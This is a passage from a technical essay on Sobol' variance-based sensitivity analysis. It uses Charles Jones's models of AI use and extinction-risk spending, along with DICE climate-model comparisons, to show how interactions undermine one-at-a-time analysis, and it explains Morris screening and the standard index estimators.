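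A standard identity, the law of total variance, gives the index its practical meaning:

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | Xi)] + E[Var(Y | Xi)].

The last term is the variance that would remain, on average, if we learned Xi. The first-order index is therefore the expected fraction by which learning Xi would reduce the variance. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes this as the "average reduction".

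The index of 0.36 is an average over all the values δ0 could take. In the example, the variance that remains after someone learns δ0 is proportional to δ0 squared, because a larger risk magnifies the uncertainty about φ and L. The variance of w would fall by 52% if δ0 turned out to be 1%, but would almost double if it turned out to be 2%. It would rise for any δ0 above about 1.44%, so on Jones's distribution there is a 28% chance that learning the true risk would leave willingness to pay more uncertain than before.

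### Interactions and the total index

Learning two inputs usually removes more variance than the sum of their first-order indices, and the excess is their interaction. For a pair of inputs, the second-order index is

Sij = Var[E(Y | Xi, Xj)] / Var(Y) − Si − Sj.

Higher-order indices follow the same pattern. The third-order index for three inputs is the share of variance that all three explain together, minus their three first-order and three pairwise indices. Three inputs have seven indices in all, the five inputs that Jones samples have 31, and ten inputs would have 1,023. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), analysts in practice consider only the first-order and total indices.

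The total index of an input adds up its first-order index and every interaction in which it takes part. Nobody has to calculate the interactions separately to obtain it, because an equivalent definition avoids them:

Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y).

The total-order index of Xi is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the value of every input except Xi. Learning those values removes the variance that the other inputs explain among themselves, leaving only the variance that Xi contributes to, alone or jointly with them.

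### Why the shares add to one

A product shows the whole decomposition in a single line of algebra. Write each input as its mean times one plus a relative deviation: δ0 = 1% × (1 + a), φ = 0.5 × (1 + b) and L = 180 × (1 + c). Each of a, b and c averages zero. Dividing w by its mean of 0.61 then gives

w/0.61 = (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc.

The expansion consists of the constant 1, three terms with one input each, three with two inputs, and one with all three. To get the variance of w/0.61, add the seven terms after the 1, square the sum, and take the average. Squaring the sum produces the seven squares a², b², c², (ab)² and so on, as well as cross terms such as a × ab = a²b.

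The cross terms average zero because the inputs are independent. For example, the average of a²b is the average of a² times the average of b, and the average of b is zero. Every other cross term also contains at least one unsquared deviation, so it averages zero too. Only the seven squares are left, and their averages add up to the variance. Dividing each average by the variance gives seven nonnegative shares that add to one.

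The same argument works for models that are not products. Sobol′ shows that any function with a finite variance has exactly one decomposition in which each term averages zero over each of its own inputs. The product of two different terms then averages zero, and the rest of the argument is the same as above. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026) use this result directly in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, where they treat the complete set of shares as a probability distribution over combinations of inputs and estimate all of them at once.

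When inputs depend on each other, the cross terms no longer vanish. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), the interaction part can then become negative, which makes the indices ambiguous as measures of importance. Suppose, as an extreme case, that L is fixed and that larger extinction risks are harder to remove, with φ exactly equal to 1 − δ0/2%. Learning either δ0 or φ would reveal the other, so each would have a first-order index of 1 and the two would add to 2. Yet both total indices would be zero, because a total index measures the variance left over after learning everything else. Jones draws his inputs independently, so his simulation avoids the problem, though the size of a risk and the difficulty of removing it may be related.

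### The seven shares of willingness to pay

The average of a² is the variance of δ0 divided by its squared mean. Statisticians call this ratio the squared coefficient of variation. When the output is a product of independent inputs, the indices depend on each input's distribution only through this ratio. A uniform distribution from zero to b, such as those of δ0 and φ, has variance b²/12 and mean b/2, so the ratio is 1/3 whatever b is. For L, the variance is 180²/12 = 2,700 and the squared mean is 32,400, so the ratio is 1/12.

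The averages of the seven squares are these ratios and their products. Their sum has a short form, because it is the expansion of the same kind of product as before:

(1 + 1/3)(1 + 1/3)(1 + 1/12) − 1 = 25/27, or about 0.926.

This is the variance of w/0.61. Multiplying it by 0.61² gives the variance of w, the 0.345 used earlier. The standard deviation of w is 0.59 years of GDP, nearly as large as the mean.

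| Term | Average square | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| δ0 alone | 1/3 | 0.36 |
| φ alone | 1/3 | 0.36 |
| L alone | 1/12 | 0.09 |
| δ0 and φ | 1/9 | 0.12 |
| δ0 and L | 1/36 | 0.03 |
| φ and L | 1/36 | 0.03 |
| δ0, φ and L | 1/108 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 25/27 | 1.00 |

The total index of δ0 is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.52, and φ has the same total. The total index of L is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.16.

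The same steps work for any number of independent inputs that multiply together. If Ci is the squared coefficient of variation of input i, and D is the product of all the factors (1 + Cj) minus 1, then

Si = Ci / D, and Ti = Si × the product of (1 + Cj) over all the other inputs.

The formula can be checked against a test function for which Sobol′ gives the indices. The function multiplies eight factors, two important and six unimportant. Each factor has a mean of 1, with a squared coefficient of variation of 1/3 for the important ones and 1/48 for the rest. The formula gives a first-order index of 0.329 for each important factor and 0.021 for each unimportant one, and an index of 0.110 for the interaction of the two important factors. All three match his figures. Willingness to pay divided by its mean is a three-factor version of the same function, with different settings.

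### Variance that belongs to no single input

The three first-order indices add to 0.81. The remaining 19% of the variance comes from interactions, mostly the one between δ0 and φ. With L at 180, raising the extinction risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.61 years' GDP to willingness to pay if spending can remove half of the risk, 1.22 if it can remove all of it, and nothing if it can remove none. The extra effect when both inputs are high comes from the two together, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

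Total indices deal with this by counting each interaction once for every input involved. The three totals therefore add to 1.20, because they count the pairwise shares twice and the three-way share three times. Total indices always add to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only when the model is a sum of separate effects (*Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy*, 2025). A chart that shows total indices as slices of a whole would be wrong for almost any model with interactions.

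*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* lists Shapley effects among the alternatives. They use a game-theory rule for sharing joint gains, which divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved when all inputs are independent. For willingness to pay, the rule would give 0.44 each to δ0 and φ and 0.12 to L, which do add to 1. But the equal division is a convention, and it hides how much of an input's influence depends on the others.

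In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) measure that dependence as the gap between an input's total and first-order indices. The gap is 0.16 for δ0 and for φ, and 0.07 for L. But interactions account for a larger share of L's total index (44%) than of the other two (31% each), because the product formula multiplies L, which varies relatively little, by two inputs that vary a lot.

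Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that the two indices of an input are equal only if the model is a function of that input plus a function of all the others. The logarithm of w meets this condition for all three inputs because it is the sum of their logarithms and a constant. On that scale there are no interactions, and the indices are about 0.48 for δ0, 0.48 for φ and 0.05 for L. Willingness to pay in years of GDP is the more natural output for a budget, and the 19% applies only to that scale.

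### Choosing what to measure and what to fix

First-order indices are the right measure for deciding which input to study first (called "factor prioritization" in the literature). On these distributions, learning the true value of either δ0 or φ would reduce the variance of willingness to pay by an expected 36%, and learning the value of life would reduce it by 9%. Setting priorities by these percentages assumes that research on each input would succeed completely and cost the same, which is doubtful because economists have decades of wage data on the value of life and nothing comparable on extinction.

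An index can also describe a group of inputs. For δ0 and φ together, it is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.84. Because w depends on these two only through their product, the removable risk, a study that measured that product precisely would achieve the full expected reduction in variance, even if it left unclear whether the total risk was large and hard to remove or small and easy to remove.

Factor fixing means deciding which inputs can safely be left at a fixed value, and it requires the total index. A low first-order index is not enough. Sobol′ gives the example of two chemical elements whose amounts hardly matter separately but matter a great deal together, because the important compounds contain both. Each would have a small first-order index, and an analyst who fixed both for that reason would discard most of the variance. The total index includes such interactions, so an input can safely be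 fixed if its total index is near zero.

Sobol′ also uses the total index to bound the error from fixing an input at a single value. He measures this error as the average squared difference between the full and simplified models, divided by the variance of the full model. The error is never smaller than the fixed input's total index. If the analyst picks the fixed value at random from the input's distribution, the error has a more than 50% chance of being less than three times that index.

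Fixing the value of life, L, at its mean of 180 gives the minimum error of 0.16, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 years' GDP in willingness to pay. Fixing L at 270, equivalent to a $15 million value of life, raises the error to 0.64. Newman and colleagues give 0.02 as an example of a scaled importance low enough to justify fixing an input. The value of life is well above that level, although an analyst who looked only at its first-order index of 0.09 might have fixed it at $10 million.

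### Why optimal spending needs a simulation

These indices describe willingness to pay and do not carry over to s, the share of GDP that society should spend. That share depends on both w and α, the rate at which spending lowers the risk. Jones derives α from the effectiveness ξ and the period T. The share cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero when α · w is 1 or less.

The effectiveness of spending, ξ, does not affect willingness to pay, but it can determine whether every other input affects s. With ξ = 0.5 and the other inputs at their baselines, raising δ0 from 0.5% to 1.5% increases optimal spending from 8.3% to 20.2% of GDP. With ξ = 0.1, the same rise in risk leaves spending at zero, because α · w only reaches 0.96. In draws where optimal spending is zero, small changes in the inputs usually have no effect on it.

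A longer period T has two opposing effects. It leaves people fewer years to lose, so raising T from 5 to 20 years lowers willingness to pay from 0.75 to 0.37 when the other inputs are at their baseline values. If willingness to pay were the only output, T would be a fourth factor in the product, with a squared coefficient of variation of about 0.04, and the first-order indices would be 0.33 each for δ0 and φ, 0.08 for L and 0.04 for T. But in the spending equation, a longer period also raises α because it gives society more years in which to spend. As a result, s cannot be written as a product of separate factors, so the formula does not apply and the indices for s have to come from sampling.

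The extinction risk δ0, the removable share φ and the value of life enter the spending equation only through w, which is why Jones gets 8.3% whether he halves δ0 or the value of life. Relative to their means, δ0 and φ also have identical distributions, so their indices for optimal spending must be equal. A simulation that finds a clear difference between them has too few draws or a mistake in its code.

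## How can interactions overturn a one-at-a-time conclusion?

When two inputs interact, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. A one-at-a-time analysis can therefore find a large effect from one baseline and no effect from another. Both of Jones's models behave this way, as his published results show.

### Years of AI use from three baselines

Jones solves his model of AI use for three curvatures and two hazards, with the growth boost at 10%. The best number of years to run the AI in each case is as follows.

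| Curvature | δ = 1% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst starts from a curvature of γ = 2 and a hazard of δ = 2%. Changing γ to 1 or 3 leaves the answer at zero years, while lowering δ to 1% raises it to 4.5 years, so only the hazard appears to matter.

A colleague who starts from γ = 2 and δ = 1% would disagree. Lowering γ to 1 then adds 35.5 years, while doubling the hazard removes only 4.5, so curvature looks about eight times as important as the hazard. From a third baseline, γ = 1 and δ = 1%, doubling the hazard removes all 40 years, slightly more than the 37.6 years lost by raising γ to 3. All three analysts use the same model and candidate values, and none has made an arithmetic error.

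The separate effects also fail to predict what happens when both inputs change. From the first baseline, the effect of γ is zero and the effect of δ is 4.5 years, so adding them predicts 4.5 years at γ = 1 and δ = 1%. The correct answer is 40 years. Adding the effects from the third baseline overstates the change instead. Moving to γ = 2 changes the run by −35.5 years and moving to δ = 2% changes it by −40 years, so adding them predicts a run of −35.5 years.

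γ matters at a 1% hazard but not at 2% because society should start running the AI only if g/δ exceeds today's value of a year of life, which Jones sets at 6 for every γ. With a 2% hazard, g/δ is 5, so no value of γ can make the AI worth using. With a 1% hazard, g/δ is 10, and γ determines how long the value of a year of life takes to rise from 6 to 10. The exact zeros at 2% exaggerate the contrast, but it remains at a hazard of 1.5%. There the same formulas give 6.7, 0.9 and 0.5 years for the three values of γ, so γ has some effect, though far less than at 1%.

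Jones draws two main lessons from the table, each by varying one parameter while holding the other fixed. The decision is very sensitive to the hazard under log utility, and it varies sharply between γ = 1 and γ = 2 when the hazard is 1%. Both statements are correct because they include their conditions. In his introduction, however, Jones says without any condition that "the curvature of utility is very important", which is true of only one column of the table.

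The variance shares from the previous section do not require a baseline. The following new calculation gives each of the six cells the same probability. The mean is 7.8 years and the variance is 210. Averaging over the two hazards gives 20, 2.3 and 1.2 years for the three curvatures, with a variance of 74. Averaging over the three curvatures gives 15.6 years at the lower hazard and zero at the higher one, with a variance of 61. The remaining 74 comes from the interaction between curvature and hazard.

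| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| γ alone | 74 | 0.35 |
| δ alone | 61 | 0.29 |
| γ and δ together | 74 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 210 | 1.00 |

(The entries do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The first and third shares are equal because γ has its whole effect in one column and none in the other, so its average effect is half the full effect and each column differs from that average by the same amount. The total indices are 0.71 for γ and 0.65 for δ, so neither input can be fixed safely. An analyst who fixed γ because it had no effect at a 2% hazard would have fixed an input involved in 71% of the variance.

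Nobody believes these six cells are equally likely, and different weights would give different shares. But the disagreement between the three baselines does not depend on the weights.

### Safety spending that never falls below 5%, except in a third of draws

In his later model, Jones calculates the share of GDP that society should spend on reducing extinction risk. At his baseline, the best share is 15.8%. His one-at-a-time table gives these results for the five inputs he later samples.

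| Input | Low value | Best spending | High value | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, δ0 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.8 | 20.8% |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Value of remaining life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the risk strikes, T | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

He concludes that spending more than 5% of GDP is optimal in all of these variations, but this does not make large spending a robust recommendation. When he draws all five inputs at random, the best spending is zero in 33.1% of the 10 million draws. The mean is 8.1% of GDP across all draws, about half the baseline answer, and about 12% among draws with any spending. Spending is positive but below 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of draws, so the optimum is usually either a substantial programme or none.

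Combining two of the table's rows shows how the zeros arise. As before, society should spend something only if α · w exceeds 1, and at the baseline it is 4.23. Lowering φ alone to 0.2 reduces it to 1.69, and lowering ξ alone to 0.2 reduces it to 1.36, so some spending is still worthwhile in each case. Lowering both to 0.2 reduces it to 0.54, so society should spend nothing.

Adding the separate effects would also have predicted zero spending. The first change lowers spending by 9.9 percentage points and the second by 8.6. Subtracting both from 15.8 gives −2.7, and since spending cannot be negative, the prediction is zero. The one-at-a-time results therefore contained enough information to cast doubt on the conclusion that spending always exceeds 5%. That conclusion failed because the table has no row in which both inputs are low.

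Corners are only part of the explanation, because the table tests φ and ξ between 0.2 and 0.8, while the simulation draws them from almost the whole interval between 0 and 1. Jones notes that cutting either one alone to a fifth of its baseline value would make zero spending optimal. A one-at-a-time table that extended to the ends of the simulation's ranges would have included zeros too.

His formula makes it possible to separate the two causes. In the following calculation, also new, the value of life and the period stay at their baselines. Spending is then zero whenever

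δ0 · φ · [−ln(1 − ξ)] < 0.00082.

For a given ξ, let p be the largest δ0 · φ that satisfies this condition, divided by the product's maximum of 2%. Then p = 0.041/[−ln(1 − ξ)]. The probability that the product of two independent uniform inputs falls below a fraction p of its maximum is p(1 − ln p), or 1 if p exceeds 1. The chance of zero spending is therefore 76% at ξ = 0.1, 23% at ξ = 0.5 and 9% at ξ = 0.9. Averaging numerically over all values of ξ gives 32%, close to the 33.1% that Jones finds when all five inputs vary.

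In about 27 of the 32 percentage points, at least one input is below the limit at which it alone brings spending to zero (0.24% for δ0, 0.12 for φ and 0.15 for ξ). In the other 6 (the figures are rounded), every input is above its limit, and spending is zero only because several are low together. So most of the zeros come from extreme values that the table left out, and about a sixth come from combinations that no one-at-a-time table could contain.

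Interactions can also justify spending when one input alone would rule it out. At least one of the three inputs is below its limit in 34% of draws, but in about 7% of all draws this happens and society should still spend something, because the other inputs are high enough to compensate. A one-at-a-time analysis over the full ranges would have shown that zero spending was possible, but using its limits to decide which draws call for spending would have misclassified about 13% of them.

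### An input whose effect changes direction

As the effectiveness of spending, ξ, increases, the best level of spending first rises and then falls, a pattern no other input in the table shows. It is 7.2% of GDP at ξ = 0.2, 15.8% at 0.5 and 12.5% at 0.8. Society should spend little when spending hardly works, but when it works very well, a small programme removes most of the removable risk and there is little reason to spend more. Jones reports that the best programme removes 15% of the removable risk at ξ = 0.2, 67% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.8.

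Analysts often present one-at-a-time results in a tornado diagram, a chart with one bar for each input. Each bar runs from the output at the input's low value to the output at its high value. Kozlova and Yeomans observe that a diagram with only two points for each input cannot show a curved relationship. The bar for ξ would run from 7.2% to 12.5%, which leaves out the baseline answer of 15.8%. At 5.3 percentage points, it would be the shortest of the five bars. Including the middle value would widen the range to 8.6 points, more than the 6.7 for T.

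A local analysis would be even more misleading. Solving the spending equation for different values of ξ shows that spending peaks at 15.9% when ξ is about 0.47. The baseline of 0.5 is close to that peak, so the slope there is nearly zero. Raising ξ by 0.1 from the baseline lowers spending by only about 0.6 percentage points, whereas raising φ by 0.1 increases it by about 2 points.

The direction of the effect also depends on the size of the extinction risk. In the next table, the middle row and middle column are from Jones, and the four corners are new solutions of his equation.

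| Effectiveness | δ0 = 0.5% | δ0 = 1% | δ0 = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.2 | 0% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| ξ = 0.5 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 16.3% |

Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases best spending by 8.8 percentage points if the risk is 0.5%, but lowers it by 6 points if the risk is 2%. The risk also matters about three times as much when spending is ineffective. Raising it from 0.5% to 2% increases best spending by 22.3 points at ξ = 0.2 and by 7.5 points at ξ = 0.8. In the top right corner (ξ = 0.2, 2% risk), adding the separate effects predicts 14.6% of GDP, but the correct figure is 22.3%. A one-at-a-time analysis covers only the middle row and column, so it can't show any of these interactions.

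### Why the corners hold so much of the space

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave the geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis that the first section introduced. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the box of input values has sides of length 1, and the ball that a one-at-a-time analysis never leaves has a radius of one half. In n dimensions the ball has the volume

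π^(n/2) / [Γ(n/2 + 1) · 2^n],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The box has a volume of 1, so this is also the fraction of the box that the ball fills.

| Inputs | Share of the box inside the ball | Corners | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 8 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 16% | 32 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1,024 | 1.58 |

The last column shows why the share falls so quickly. A corner differs from the centre by one half in every input, so its distance from the centre is half the square root of n. That distance grows with each added input, while the ball's radius stays at one half. With the five inputs that Jones samples, 84% of the box is outside the ball.

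The argument describes only the space of inputs and implies nothing by itself about the output. If the model is a sum of separate effects, an analyst can work out the output everywhere from its values along the axes, so leaving 84% of the space unexplored does no harm. Saltelli and colleagues make this exception for models proven to be linear, but they could establish linearity in only 7% of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed. In 61%, the model was clearly nonlinear. The volume of the corners also matters only to the extent that the corners are plausible. Someone who thought all the inputs were probably close to their baselines would give the corners much less weight than their volume suggests.

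Neither qualification offers much protection in the spending model, because the inputs interact and Jones uses uniform distributions, under which the volume of a region is its probability. The region of zero spending has a probability of about a third, so it takes up about a third of the box. Jones's table reports eleven points in the box, the baseline and two values for each of five inputs, and none of them is in that region. Eleven points chosen at random would have included at least one zero with probability 1 − 0.669^11, or about 98.8%.

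### Comparisons from climate economics

*Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) compares the two approaches on a larger model, the 2007 version of DICE, which links the world economy to the climate. William Nordhaus built DICE to study climate policy. He had selected eight uncertain inputs and moved each, one at a time, by between one and six standard deviations. One of his outputs was the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more ton.

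His ranking depends on how far he moves each parameter from its mean. With all parameters at their means, the social cost of carbon is $28.10 a ton. The strength of climate damages always has the largest effect, but the second-largest effect varies. A change of one standard deviation in climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) raises the cost to $38.07, and the same change in productivity growth raises it to $36.07. At two standard deviations, productivity growth has the larger effect of the two, at $48.08 against $46.44. At three, climate sensitivity does again.

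The effect of productivity growth on global emissions in 2105 changes direction, as the effect of ξ does in Jones's model. Emissions rise from 19 billion tons of carbon a year at the mean to 104 billion at four standard deviations, then fall to 25 billion at six. An analyst who looked only at the largest step would rank productivity growth behind two inputs that have much less effect at every smaller step.

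Anderson and colleagues then varied the same eight inputs together, using Nordhaus's distributions. The second-order indices, which measure interactions between pairs of inputs, add up to 0.42 for the social cost of carbon and 0.61 for emissions. The strongest interaction for emissions is between climate damages and climate sensitivity. Yet neither changes emissions by more than about 3% on its own, even at six standard deviations, so someone reading a one-at-a-time table would have had no reason to study them.

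For the social cost of carbon, the paper reports that the strongest interaction is between productivity growth and the cost of the backstop, a technology that could replace all fossil fuels. Alone, the backstop's cost has practically no effect at any step. I would have expected this pair for emissions, and damages and climate sensitivity for the social cost of carbon, since those two directly determine what a ton of carbon costs. If the paper swapped the pairs, the same lesson would hold for emissions, because the backstop's cost has almost no separate effect on them either.

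Some one-at-a-time conclusions held. When all eight inputs vary, the three that most affect the social cost of carbon are damages, climate sensitivity and productivity growth, which are also the top three in Nordhaus's table.

In a second exercise, Anderson and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, varying all 51 inputs by up to 10% in either direction. They ranked each input by how much the output's whole probability distribution would change if that input's value were known. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs came first for any of the five outputs, and three never reached the top ten. The most influential input for the social cost of carbon was the elasticity of capital, which measures how strongly economic output responds to investment. For the combined welfare of all generations, it was the curvature of utility, which is γ in Jones's models.

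This second result is weaker evidence against Nordhaus than it looks, because giving every input a range of 10% treats climate sensitivity as though scientists knew it as precisely as economists know the economy's starting point. Ranges of 5% and 20% gave consistent results, but they too were the same for every input. The exercise does show that a preliminary choice of inputs should itself be tested. If an analyst fixes 43 inputs at the start, analyzing the other eight cannot reveal what those 43 would have contributed.

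Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *Deep uncertainty quantification*, studied a more elaborate model based on DICE, with random shocks and a planner who gradually learns the true climate sensitivity. Solving such a model once can take more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and Sobol indices usually require thousands of solutions, so they trained a neural network to approximate the solution for all values of the uncertain inputs at once. From this they built a second, faster approximation of the social cost of carbon and used it to compute the indices. Climate sensitivity and the damage function account for most of the variance. Both also ranked high in Nordhaus's simple table, so in this case the Sobol indices largely confirm the table's ranking and add each input's share of the variance, which the table could not provide.

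### What a one-at-a-time table is good for

Processor time is a serious argument for one-at-a-time analysis when each solution takes days, but it has no force for Jones's models.

A better defence of varying one input at a time is that the results are easier to check and explain. Each row of Jones's spending table is the solution to one equation in one unknown, so a reader can check it with a calculator. The rows also help explain the pattern in the results. For example, his figures for how much of the removable risk disappears show why spending falls when it becomes very effective. The summary of his simulation offers no comparable explanation. Its mean of 8.1% and 33.1% chance of zero spending do not show whether a longer wait for the risk should raise or lower spending.

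A one-at-a-time table shows the direction of an input's effect near the baseline, and for some inputs that direction holds everywhere. In the model of AI use, a higher hazard or a higher curvature never lengthens the best run. The direction of the growth boost's effect, however, depends on curvature. With a 1% hazard, raising the boost from 20% to 50% a year lengthens the run from 70 to 88 years under log utility but shortens it from 5.5 to 4.0 years at γ = 2, where society sooner reaches the consumption at which it should stop. A one-at-a-time table would show only one of these effects, depending on its baseline.

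Saltelli and colleagues found one-at-a-time methods in 34% of the papers they reviewed and global methods in 41%. In economics and finance, they often saw researchers combine, as Jones does, a simulation that varies all the inputs together with a table that varies one at a time. They suspect the researchers did not realise they could plot the simulated outputs against each input to see which ones mattered. Kozlova and Yeomans, who reviewed 131 papers on investment under uncertainty, consider this combination better than a one-at-a-time table alone. Jones's simulation exposed the zeros, which he reports prominently. One more row in his table, with φ and ξ both at 0.2, would have revealed the first of them before he ran the simulation.

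## How are the indices computed, and when is Morris screening enough?

The results of a one-at-a-time analysis depend on its baseline, and the simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis from many baselines. Max Morris proposed this in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. His method, now called Morris screening, needs far fewer model runs than Sobol indices do, but it gives less information.

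### Trajectories through a grid

The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and allows it a few equally spaced levels, so the possible combinations form a grid. Starting from a random point on the grid, the analyst changes the inputs one at a time by a fixed step, in random order and without resetting earlier inputs, until each has changed once. The resulting sequence of points is called a trajectory. The change in output at each step, divided by the step size, is an elementary effect of the input that changed.

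With k inputs, a trajectory takes k + 1 runs, because each run between the first and last ends one step and begins the next. Therefore, r trajectories take r(k + 1) runs and give r elementary effects for each input. For the five inputs that Jones samples in his spending model, ten trajectories would take 60 runs. pyDOE3's documentation, *Sampling Designs*, recommends the method for preliminary work on models with many inputs because it needs so few runs.

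Morris screening has to use random starting points. Newman and colleagues describe holding the other inputs at default values while one input varies, but that would only be a more detailed one-at-a-time analysis.

Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean and standard deviation. The mean can hide an important input because positive and negative effects cancel. In Jones's spending model, raising the effectiveness ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 either raises the best level of spending by 8.8 percentage points or lowers it by 6, depending on the extinction risk. The mean of these two effects is 1.4 points, but the mean of their absolute values is 7.4. In 2007 Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli proposed using this mean absolute effect, written μ*, which most analysts now report.

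### Eight runs of the simple model

Jones's model of AI use is small enough to work through by hand. Let curvature γ be 1 or 2, the growth boost g 5% or 10%, and the hazard δ 0.5% or 1%. His formulas give these optimal years of AI use:

| Growth boost and hazard | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 5%, δ = 0.5% | 80 | 9.0 |
| g = 5%, δ = 1% | 0 | 0 |
| g = 10%, δ = 0.5% | 140 | 11.0 |
| g = 10%, δ = 1% | 40 | 4.5 |

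Because each input has only two levels, a step covers its whole range, and the elementary effect is the difference between two model evaluations. One trajectory starts at γ = 1, g = 10% and δ = 0.5%, where the best run is 140 years. Raising γ to 2 shortens the best run to 11.0 years, an effect of −129. Raising δ to 1% then shortens it to 4.5 years, an effect of −6.5. Lowering g to 5% then shortens it to zero, so the effect of raising g is +4.5.

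The four remaining runs can form a second trajectory, which starts at γ = 2, g = 5% and δ = 0.5% and changes γ, δ and g in that order. The effects are −71 years for γ, −80 for δ and +40 for g. Over the two trajectories, the mean absolute effects are 100 years for γ, 43 for δ and 22 for g.

The same eight runs give four elementary effects for each input, one for each combination of the other two inputs' values. The results below use all four effects and are new calculations from Jones's formulas.

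| Input | Elementary effects (years) | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | −71, 0, −129, −35 | 59 | 55 |
| δ | −80, −100, −9, −6 | 49 | 48 |
| g | +60, +40, +2, +5 | 27 | 28 |

The two trajectories ranked the inputs correctly but overstated the effect of γ by 70%, because both happened to change γ while the hazard was low. A single trajectory would be much less reliable. Of the 24 possible routes through this grid, counting a route and its reverse as one, curvature has the largest effect along 11, the hazard along another 11, and the growth boost along 2.

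Adding trajectories reduces this noise slowly. With ten random trajectories, the standard error of the difference between the mean absolute effects of γ and δ is about 20 years, twice the difference. An analyst would need about 160 trajectories to bring the standard error down to half the difference. In practice, no one would sample a grid with only eight points, but larger grids have the same problem. Morris screening is therefore a poor way to rank two inputs of similar importance.

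Morris screening is much better at finding inputs that hardly matter. An input that never affects the output has an elementary effect of zero in every trajectory, while an input that matters is unlikely to have a zero effect in many trajectories. The effect of γ is zero at one of the four combinations of g and δ, so one trajectory has a one-in-four chance of missing it. The chance that five independent trajectories all miss it is 1 in 1,024.

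Rescaling the inputs also matters because it can change their ranking. Pujol's *morris*, the manual page for a widely used program, strongly recommends it for inputs that differ in order of magnitude. In the eight runs, δ changes by 0.005, g by 0.05 and γ by 1. Dividing by these unscaled steps would give mean absolute effects of about 9,800 years per unit of δ, 530 per unit of g and 59 per unit of γ, so curvature (γ) would rank last instead of first.

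### What a large standard deviation can mean

In the eight runs, each input's standard deviation is about as large as its mean absolute effect, so the effect of every input varies greatly across the input space. The input may interact with others, or the output may respond to it along a curve, so that the same step has a larger effect in one part of the input's range than in another. With only two levels, each input always takes the same step, which rules out curvature as the cause, so the standard deviations in the table must come from interactions.

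With more than two levels, the standard deviation can reflect both nonlinearity and interaction. Under log utility, the best run length T* equals 1/δ − 6/g wherever that is positive, so the hazard δ and the growth boost g do not interact. Suppose the hazard has four levels between 0.5% and 1.5%, each step moves it by two levels, and g stays at 10% or above, which keeps T* positive. A step up from 0.5% shortens the best run by 114 years, and a step up from 0.83% shortens it by 53. Dividing by the step size, two thirds of the hazard's range, gives effects of −171 and −80. If trajectories take both steps equally often, the mean absolute effect is 126 and the standard deviation is 46, which is due entirely to nonlinearity in δ.

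*An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* groups interactions and nonlinearity into one category, "interaction (or nonlinear)" effects. Unlike the original method, it limits the expected share of false positives among the effects it flags as important. Sobol indices separate interactions from nonlinearity, because curvature counts towards both the first-order and total indices, while interactions count only towards the total. In the example with log utility, the hazard's two indices are equal because it has no interactions with other inputs.

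### Two samples and their hybrids

The definition of a first-order index includes the variance of an average. Calculating this directly could mean fixing the extinction risk at 1,000 values and running the model 1,000 times at each, or a million runs for one input. The standard algorithm avoids this nested loop by reusing runs.

The computation starts with two independent random samples, A and B, each a matrix with N rows, one for each draw, and k columns, one for each input. For every input i, the analyst then builds a hybrid matrix by copying A and replacing its column i with column i from B. The model runs once on every row of A, B and the k hybrids, for a total of N(k + 2) runs.

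Write yA, yB and yi for the outputs from the same row of A, of B and of hybrid i. The rows behind yB and yi have the same value of input i and independent values of everything else. Any tendency of the two outputs to be high or low together must therefore come from input i alone, and their covariance equals Var[E(Y | Xi)], the numerator of the first-order index. Saltelli's estimator uses this fact:

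Si ≈ (1/N) · Σ yB · (yi − yA) / Var(Y),

where the sum runs over the N rows. Subtracting yA removes the squared mean of the output, which would otherwise be part of the average product of yB and yi.

For the total index, the useful pair is yA and yi, whose rows differ only in input i. Jansen's estimator is

Ti ≈ (1/2N) · Σ (yA − yi)² / Var(Y).

The 2 is there because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Jansen also has an estimator for the first-order index, which compares yB with yi:

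Si ≈ 1 − (1/2N) · Σ (yB − yi)² / Var(Y).

In all three formulas, the analyst estimates Var(Y) from the outputs of A and B.

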